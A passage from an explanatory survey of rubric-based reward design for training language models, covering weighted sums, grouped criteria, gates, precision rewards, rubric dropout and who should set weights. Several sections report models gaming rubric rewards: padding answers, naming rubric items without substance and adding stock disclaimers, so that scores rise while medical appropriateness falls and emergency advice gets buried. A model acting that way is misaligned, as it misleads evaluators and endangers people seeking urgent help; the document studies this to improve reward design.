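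In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that scores 0.9 for meeting the criterion but 0.1 for containing the content gets 0.1. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a biomedical question-answering test, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher after training with MetaRubric than after training with an ordinary fixed judge. MetaRubric also adjusts the weights, rewrites vague criteria and adds a separate reward for facts that a small model can recover from the answer, so these gains don't show how much the three-score rule contributed.

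### Fuller answers that judges like less

Training with a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained this way with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. The same three models made both comparisons, so the quality of the judge can't easily explain the reversal.

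The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Even without a rubric, the panel judged by a standard. Its instructions listed conciseness and relevance among the qualities to rate, and favored a short, accurate answer over a longer list with several errors. Someone who cared mainly about completeness might prefer the trained model, but its drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

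The rubrics gave little weight to the qualities that declined. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what each one checked. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to avoid something, such as an error or an invented detail, carried 8.6 percent. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

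During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, where the share met rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A model can add a standard disclaimer to almost any medical answer. On criteria for specific factual statements, which require knowledge of the question, the share met rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 percent.

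Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false ones. The proportion of false claims hardly changed with the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to have come mostly from making more claims.

None of this proves that the weights caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link as correlational. They did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics, and they had only one training run for each setup.

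### Higher coverage, worse decisions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changed the reward directly. It trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with a weighted-sum reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each question, which resemble those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

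Across three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. The researchers also repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps. Most of the fall in appropriateness had happened by about step 100 or earlier, including a drop from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

One test message was just "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that an emergency referral should not be "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect." In another case, the model correctly advised calling 911, but only after more than 2,000 characters, where a frightened reader could easily have missed it.

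The size of the fall depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which recorded a loss of 28.1 points, while a judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a loss of 8.2. On HealthBench's own test of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, close to the physicians' 0.65 with one another, though it did worse on criteria about complex responses.

### Why models collect the cheap points first

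A weighted sum counts every point equally, however hard it is to earn. Suppose a 100-point rubric gives 5 points for correctly deciding whether the patient needs emergency care and 5 for reminding the patient to drink fluids. The model makes the right decision half the time and includes the reminder in 20 percent of its answers. If it learns to include the reminder every time, which takes one more sentence, its average score rises by 4 points. If it learns to make the right decision 60 percent of the time, which takes better medical judgment, its average score rises by only 0.5 points.

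Before training the model, the researchers checked this incentive by editing its answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Just rewording an answer moved the reward by 1.1, so the effects of the last two edits were too small to distinguish from noise. Deleting the main recommendation and naming a rubric item could together raise an answer's reward by about 6 points.

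This is compensation, as in the chest-pain rubric. Training makes it worse because a model can usually learn to get the easy points reliably before the harder ones.

### Is the sum at fault, or the missing criteria?

The paper's proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of medical care, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

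The researchers compared this with several other changes to the reward:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
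| One overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Sum with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Groups with failure clauses and the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Cutting answers by 42 percent barely helped, so length alone wasn't the cause. Sensible new weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate items, and penalized unnecessary tests. The fluids example suggests why this failed. If the emergency decision were tripled to 15 points, the ten-percentage-point improvement in accuracy would add about 1.4 percent of the total score, while the reminder would still add 3.6 percent.

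The strongest evidence against the sum is the word-for-word grouping, which raised appropriateness by 8.9 points without changing any of the criteria. That is about a third of what training had lost. The single overall mark, which Gunjal and colleagues had also tried, did slightly better. But a judge giving an overall mark can also consider faults that no criterion mentions, so its gain may not come only from dropping the sum.

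Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what rubrics leave out, and another result in the table supports them. The added criterion required answers to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the plain sum, it raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as the grouping did. Adding it to the groups raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, and adding it to the single overall mark raised it from 36.7 to 44.1. This is a favorable test of their explanation, because the criterion describes nearly the same qualities as the physicians' criteria and had a sixth to a third of the total weight. Still, the sum and the missing criteria both seem to contribute to the problem, so fixing only one isn't enough.

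None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. That model scored 54.1 partly because it gave short, cautious answers that missed many requirements, so some loss might be acceptable in exchange for fuller advice, but a fall to 26.0 is much harder to justify.

Two other approaches came closer or did better. One was a *KL penalty*, which penalizes a model for moving far from its original behavior. With a moderate penalty, the grouped reward reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the plain sum. The other approach replaced reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate RubricHub's released answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts under the rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's level, but accuracy on a multiple-choice medical test fell by 5.7 points. Rubrics may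 be safer for choosing among a few finished answers than for hundreds of rounds of training, which give a model many more chances to exploit the rubrics' weaknesses.

### Gates, ordered checks, groups and graphs

A designer can keep partial credit while limiting how much a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another. OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, the documentation for a toolkit used to build training environments, shows several ways to combine scores for a computer program. Suppose passing tests has a weight of 0.7 and tidy code a weight of 0.3. A program that gets full marks for tidiness but passes only 40 percent of the tests scores 0.58 under a weighted sum. If a *gate* requires it to pass at least half the tests, the same program scores zero. *Ordered checks* test whether the program compiles, then whether it passes enough tests, and then its style. They stop at the first failure,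 so the later checks don't have to run.

A gate can create a sharp jump in the reward. In this example, a tidy program that passes just under half the tests scores zero, while one that passes exactly half scores 0.65. Whoever sets the threshold therefore affects which failures the model can learn from.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Their method, RLR3, divides criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise the reward is a weighted sum, so meeting additional criteria can raise the reward only for answers that pass the gate.

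With RLR3, the average score on 15 tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than after training on final answers alone. RLR3 also uses programs instead of a judge wherever it can. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a position, without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. Yu and colleagues didn't test the gate separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from it.

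A more selective rule makes some criteria prerequisites for others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that Lv and colleagues (2026) link the criteria in a graph and withhold credit for a criterion unless the answer meets the ones it depends on. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric, for example, an answer might earn credit for explaining the partial dose only if it also recommended that dose. This avoids canceling credit for unrelated strengths, but someone has to decide and record which criteria depend on which.

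Conjunctive groups need no such graph, and they change how much reward each improvement adds. Suppose a group of three criteria earns 30 points only if all three are met, and the model gets the emergency decision right 20 percent of the time, lists warning signs 90 percent of the time and gives the fluids reminder 80 percent of the time. If these are independent, the group earns an average of 30 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 4.3 points. Making the reminder 10 percentage points more frequent adds 0.5 points, while the same improvement in the emergency decision adds 2.2. If each criterion earned 10 points separately, either improvement would add 1 point.

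Requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group weakens the training signal. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, 63 to 66 percent of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards, so those sets contributed nothing to GRPO training. The share would be about the same if only one answer in 20 passed, since 0.95⁸ is 0.66. Appropriateness was the same as with several groups, at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. Giving each group four possible scores instead of two worked about as well, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be necessary.

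One of the published rubrics shows how much judgment the grouping still involves. The question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its 32 criteria became four groups:

| Group | Points | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Explaining the possible causes | 118 | 51% |
| Describing the tests to expect | 36 | 15% |
| Communicating clearly | 20 | 9% |

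An answer that never sends the person to urgent care can still earn 75 percent of the points, because the reward still adds up points across groups. An answer can also lose all 59 emergency points if it sends them there but doesn't tell them not to eat or drink beforehand. Each group is worth the sum of its members' original weights, so explaining causes gets twice the weight of recognizing the emergency, whether or not a physician would want that.

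### Heavier penalties and a reward for precision

If rubrics say too little about what to avoid, giving more weight to those criteria seems an obvious remedy. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested it by having a language model increase the weights of all the absence criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions and had GPT-5.4 compare its answers with the untrained model's. The last two columns show how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model:

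| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred, RubricHub | Preferred, HealthBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Heavier weights on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 74.1% |

*Precision* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The heavier weights didn't improve it, and they helped slightly on one test and hurt slightly on the other. Part of the reason may be that absence criteria had little weight to begin with. If they hold 8.6 percent of the weight, doubling them raises their share to only about 16 percent. Absence criteria also cover only the mistakes the rubric's writer anticipated.

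FORK, the researchers' own method, makes precision part of the reward instead. It combines precision P and rubric coverage C as

reward = (1 + β²)PC / (β²P + C)

where β sets how much coverage counts. With β at 1, an answer with 80 percent coverage and 20 percent precision earns 0.32, while one with 50 percent of each earns 0.50. Their ordinary averages would be equal. When Ryu and colleagues used the ordinary average in training, coverage fell to 26.2 percent because the model gained more by raising precision. Compensation had simply moved from the criteria to the two halves of the reward.

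To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge matches them to the rubric. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point leaves less credit for each sentence. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. This gives the rubric more power under FORK than under a weighted sum. A useful warning that the rubric's writer forgot now lowers the score instead of earning nothing, because a sentence that matches no criterion can never count as necessary.

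FORK's answers averaged about 3,500 characters, compared with 9,200 for the weighted sum. On science questions, a version of FORK that gave coverage more weight won 61.5 percent of comparisons with the untrained model, while the weighted sum won 38.6 percent. But on ResearchQA, a test of questions about academic research, this version met 58.9 percent of the rubric, compared with 64.4 percent for the weighted sum. A reader who wants a thorough survey might prefer the longer answers.

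### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The idea is that a stock phrase can't reliably earn credit if the criterion it satisfies is often left out.

They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check progress on other questions. These are the stronger judge's scores with the full rubric and with about half of it dropped:

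| Test | Best score, full rubric | Best score, dropout | Late average, full rubric | Late average, dropout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On both tests, an ordinary run stopped at its best point would have scored higher than the average late in training with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score kept rising after the answers had begun to get worse, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much to run.

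Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that doesn't require a judge to read the answers. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In their four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

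Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If a rubric repeats a requirement three times and each copy has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave slightly worse late results than keeping them all, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

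Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, Tyagi and colleagues' method of giving more weight to criteria on which answers vary. Late in training, POW3R averaged 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2 for unchanged weights, although their best scores were nearly equal. Criteria that separate answers well may also be the ones a model is learning to exploit. The result suggests that a method can help early in training and do damage later, but it doesn't settle whether POW3R is harmful, because Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once and Tyagi and colleagues had found gains on HealthBench.

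Dropout leaves each criterion's average share of the reward roughly unchanged. It makes exploiting a single criterion less reliable, but it doesn't stop an answer from making up for missing advice with easier points.

### Where a weighted sum helped

The results outside medicine are more mixed. The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate models for four domains and scored them on the same four general criteria: addressing the main request first, adapting to the user, including only helpful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change in that score from the untrained model. The last two columns show how often each of two judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained with a weighted sum, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

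| Domain | Weighted sum | Groups with failure clauses | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing improved by every measure, and the trained model's score on WritingBench, a separate test, rose from 49.2 to 64.6. The form of the criteria may explain part of the difference between domains. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine but only 1.3 in writing, which was indistinguishable from zero. In science it didn't raise the reward, because criteria there often require a derivation, which a model can't produce just by mentioning a term.

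That can't be the whole explanation, because adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward in every domain. In writing, it raised the reward by 18.9 points, so the model had an incentive to pad there too, yet its writing improved. The trained model may have worked the extra material into its stories and essays instead of attaching it at the end, but the researchers leave the question open. The science rubrics also had about 7 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric.

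In science, the judges DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna disagreed about whether training helped. The trained model's answers covered more of what the questions required, and its ResearchQA score rose from 51.8 to 62.9, but the answers were also full of repetition and unhelpful material. Among the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1 percent passed the criterion against such material, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra coverage worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

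## Who should have the say over the weights?

No single group has the best claim to decide everything that goes into a weight. Experts know most about what happens when an answer misses a criterion, but they can't work out from that alone how much the consequences matter. The people who live with the consequences have at least as good a claim to decide that. Someone must also combine many people's opinions into one set of numbers, and the method they use can determine which answer scores highest.

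### Who has a claim?

Developers have a claim to set the weights because they train the system, see how it fails and answer for the harm. They may also notice risks that aren't visible in any single reply. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes a survey on how the company's models should behave, gives the example of permissive rules that could enable mass manipulation across its platform. But if developers decide alone, a few companies set priorities for everyone, and those companies have commercial reasons to favor some answers. OpenAI writes that no single institution should define ideal behavior for everybody.

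Domain experts can spot errors that users miss. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary users had compared pairs of answers to medical questions, and physicians then compared 7,034 of the same pairs. The physicians agreed with the users only 60 to 64 percent of the time, and the project based its rubrics on the physicians' majority verdict.

The physicians also disagreed among themselves. The three who judged each pair all agreed in 55.2 percent of cases and split two to one in the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70 percent of the time on average. The verdicts also don't show why physicians and users differed. A physician might reject an answer because the dose is wrong, which a user couldn't know, or because it spends too long on reassurance, which a user may reasonably want.

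Users have the best claim to decide the weights for matters such as tone and length, where one person's choice affects others little. Their claim is weaker when an answer affects someone else. In one test question from OpenAI's survey, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The applicants have the most at stake but aren't part of the conversation.

Personalized weights don't necessarily give users control. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) infers a user's criteria from past behavior. A system could use such a rubric without the user choosing any of the weights, and past behavior may include habits the user would like to change.

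The people a system portrays or affects may know things that its developers and users don't. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants helped define what a good picture of a guide cane, a Kasavu saree or a mridangam drum should show. It is hard to decide who speaks for a group. Johnson and colleagues treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives, and the research team chose the six objects studied.

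The wider public has a claim to a say over the weights because a model's default behavior reaches nearly everyone. People may also accept a rule they dislike if they had a fair part in making it. But a majority can outvote the group that a criterion protects, and most voters won't know the relevant medicine or law.

### Separating facts from priorities

Some of these claims conflict less once the factual part of a weight is separated from the value judgment. Suppose that advising everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 readers and causes 100 unnecessary trips. Physicians and ambulance services can estimate both numbers. But the advice is worth giving only if preventing one death justifies 50 unnecessary trips, and medical training doesn't establish whether it does.

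Nearly everyone would accept far more than 50 trips, so the facts are enough to decide this case. But people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether to include a warning that prevents one minor injury per 1,000 readers and frightens 200 of them.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides authority in a similar way. A *composite indicator* combines several measurements of a country into one score, much as a rubric does for an answer. The handbook recommends that biodiversity experts weight the parts of a biodiversity index, but it considers "ordinary voters" the right experts on the relative weights of the economy, society and the environment. For a medical rubric, physicians could weight the items under accuracy, and a broader group could weight accuracy against clarity, caution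 and length.

The division isn't always clear. The OECD warns that experts may give extra points to problems they think governments have neglected, which measures urgency more than importance. Experience can also inform priorities. A nurse who has watched patients ignore long instructions has some idea of how much brevity matters. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried a process in which 500 Americans judged which values were wiser in a given situation. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked near the top, although nobody had identified those people as experts beforehand.

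### Three raters and two winners

Suppose three raters divide a weight of 1 between criteria A and B. The first gives A 0.9, and the other two each give it 0.4. One answer meets only A and another meets only B. Two of the three raters prefer the answer that meets B, but the average weights favor the other one:

| Way of combining | Weight on A | Weight on B | Winning answer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average | 0.57 | 0.43 | Meets A |
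| Median | 0.40 | 0.60 | Meets B |
| Majority vote on the answers | – | – | Meets B |
| Highest score from the least satisfied rater | – | – | Meets A |
| Separate rubrics | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | A for one rater, B for two |

Averaging preserves how far apart each rater puts the criteria. The first rater's gap of 0.8 outweighs the other two raters' gaps of 0.2 each, so A wins even though most raters prefer B. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, which Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, call a serious flaw. If the second rater gave A zero instead of 0.4, A's average would fall to 0.43 and B would win.

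The same exaggeration leaves the median at 0.4. However, using the median can leave a large minority with no influence. If 100 people put all the weight on A and 99 put it all on B, the median gives A all the weight, while the average splits it almost evenly. Medians also may not add up to 1. If three raters each give 0.8 to a different criterion and 0.1 to each of the other two, every median is 0.1 and the total is 0.3.

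Freeman and colleagues designed a rule that resists exaggeration and still gives minorities a proportional share. For two criteria and three raters, it adds fixed votes of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, then takes the median of all seven votes, which here gives A a weight of 0.4. With the 199 voters, it gives A 50.3 percent. With more than two criteria, the added votes shift until the medians total 1.

Their rule was designed to divide budgets fairly, but using it to set reward weights doesn't divide a model's behavior fairly. A city that gives schools 50.3 percent of its money still has 49.7 percent for parks. But if an answer can meet only A or B, a model trained with a weight of 0.503 on A learns to meet A every time, and the 99 people who wanted B get nothing despite having nearly half the weight.

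A majority vote counts the people on each side but ignores how strongly they feel. Raising the lowest score protects the first rater, who would give the answer that meets B only 0.1, but it lets one person overrule two. The OECD cites Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that there is no perfect rule for combining rankings.

Separate rubrics avoid the problem when each person can receive a different answer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a shared set of reward functions and separate weights for each annotator, and the resulting models stand in for members of a jury. But a public health notice has to be the same for everyone, so someone must still decide how to combine the jury's verdicts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers report who sets any limits on acceptable views and whether those limits suppress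 some groups more than others.

### What have participants been allowed to choose?

Participants in the best-known public experiment chose criteria but not weights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The result was a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge which of two responses is better. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones.

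The researchers selected from these statements by sorting participants into two groups based on their voting patterns, then multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. If 95 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.475, below the cutoff of 0.723. It would have failed even if the first group was twice as large as the second, which would mean 80 percent of all participants agreed.

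*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That is only partly true, because the formula lets a small group block a statement it dislikes. But a small group can't get a statement adopted when the larger group is indifferent, since "Pass / Unsure" doesn't count as agreement. A principle that matters greatly to disabled people, for example, needs broad support from everyone else.

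The researchers set the cutoff to match the 95 ideas in the constitution of Anthropic, which trained the model. They merged similar statements so that repetition wouldn't add weight, and chose not to use popular principles more often in training. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about equally well on tests of mathematics and knowledge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

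OpenAI's survey let people influence both criteria and weights. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each question, rated prepared criteria from −10 to 10, and could add and rate their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned these ratings into rubrics. In the full version, a criterion counts for

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The researchers chose this formula, and it has surprising effects. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 gets a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. One that a single participant writes and rates at 10 also gets a weight of 10, because nobody else saw it to rate it. A criterion that half the raters score 10 and the other half −10 gets a weight of zero, the same as one that nobody cares about.

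The full rubrics also keep overlapping requests. For a question about universal basic income, four of the 13 published criteria ask in different words for evidence from real programs. The repetition might show that many people want this evidence, but it also gives an answer credit several times for the same content. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a less informative answer wins because one recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

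A shorter version of each rubric keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria and weights them equally. This removes most duplicates, along with many minority views. For example, the short rubric for a question about polygyny in rural Senegal omits the full rubric's request for relevant Islamic context. Both versions ranked about three-quarters of pairs of new replies in the same order as the crowd, so the exact weights seem to have mattered little once the ratings had determined which criteria were kept.

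Hitzig and colleagues used these weights to compare models, not to train them. OpenAI separately used the survey to propose changes to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that collective projects can fall short of democratic legitimacy. Both projects gave the public real influence, but the researchers still controlled the formulas and the final selection.

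Some projects simulate participation instead. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria as a linguist, an AI researcher and other characters, then merges the lists. The merging instructions tell the model to treat some criteria as "perspective-specific artifacts." This may remove irrelevant criteria, but the model could also mistake a concern that only one group would raise for an artifact.

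### Remedies from composite indicators

Disputes over composite indicators have produced three remedies that also apply to rewards: publishing the weights, testing other plausible weights, and asking people to compare concrete improvements. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" and shows their effect on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland came first under all five weighting methods. South Korea came fifth when all eight measurements counted equally but second when the weights came from pairwise comparisons, which gave more weight to the measurements on which it did well.

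Publishing the weights lets people find trade-offs they reject, such as letting an answer make up for missing a vital item by meeting two minor ones. It doesn't show which criteria affect training, since a heavily weighted item has no effect when every answer meets it. It also doesn't show whether the trained model follows the published standard. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it.

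The second remedy is *sensitivity analysis*, which recalculates the scores under many plausible sets of weights to see which rankings stay the same. One of Hitzig and colleagues' examples compares two GPT-5 models' replies to a parent who wants to talk to a child about being gay. One reply met two of the four criteria, and the other met all four. Some people might object to the criterion that the parent should express unconditional love. Removing it changes the scores to two of three and three of three, which leaves the order unchanged, and no set of positive weights could reverse it.

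This test is easy to run on finished answers, but its results can be misleading about training. Suppose nearly all of a model's current answers meet both A and B or neither. Changing A's weight from 0.55 to 0.45 would then hardly affect their ranking. But if a new word limit leaves room for only one criterion, training with a weight of 0.55 teaches the model to choose A, and training with 0.45 teaches it to choose B. Conversely, a change in weights may reverse the ranking of many pairs of flawed answers but make no difference to the final model, if it can learn to meet every criterion.

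Testing a reward's sensitivity therefore requires training more than one model. Retraining for thousands of weight sets would cost too much, but a developer could train with the highest and lowest plausible values of the most disputed weight. If both models behave alike, the dispute matters little in practice. If they don't, people can compare the models' behavior directly.

The third remedy is to have people choose between specific outcomes instead of asking them about importance. In *conjoint analysis*, people rank complete scenarios, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature contributed to their choices. The OECD says that asking about importance is unlikely to reveal what people would give up. It also advises against asking experts to divide points among more than 10 or 12 items, and many rubrics contain more than that.

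OpenAI's survey offers some evidence for this advice, because its participants both rated criteria and ranked replies. The full rubrics, built from their ratings, matched the crowd's ranking of the original replies on only 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Poorly worded criteria and the scoring formula may explain part of the mismatch. Still, the ratings alone would have given a developer a poor guide to which replies these people preferred.

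Conjoint analysis has limits too. The results depend on who takes part and how the researchers frame the choices, and people can't allow for medical consequences they don't know about. Comparing single replies also reveals little about how often a model should be allowed to fail. A physician might approve every weight in the chest-pain rubric and still refuse to release the higher-scoring model if it left out the ambulance advice in 15 percent of replies. The developer would need to show her how often each model fails to learn of her objection.
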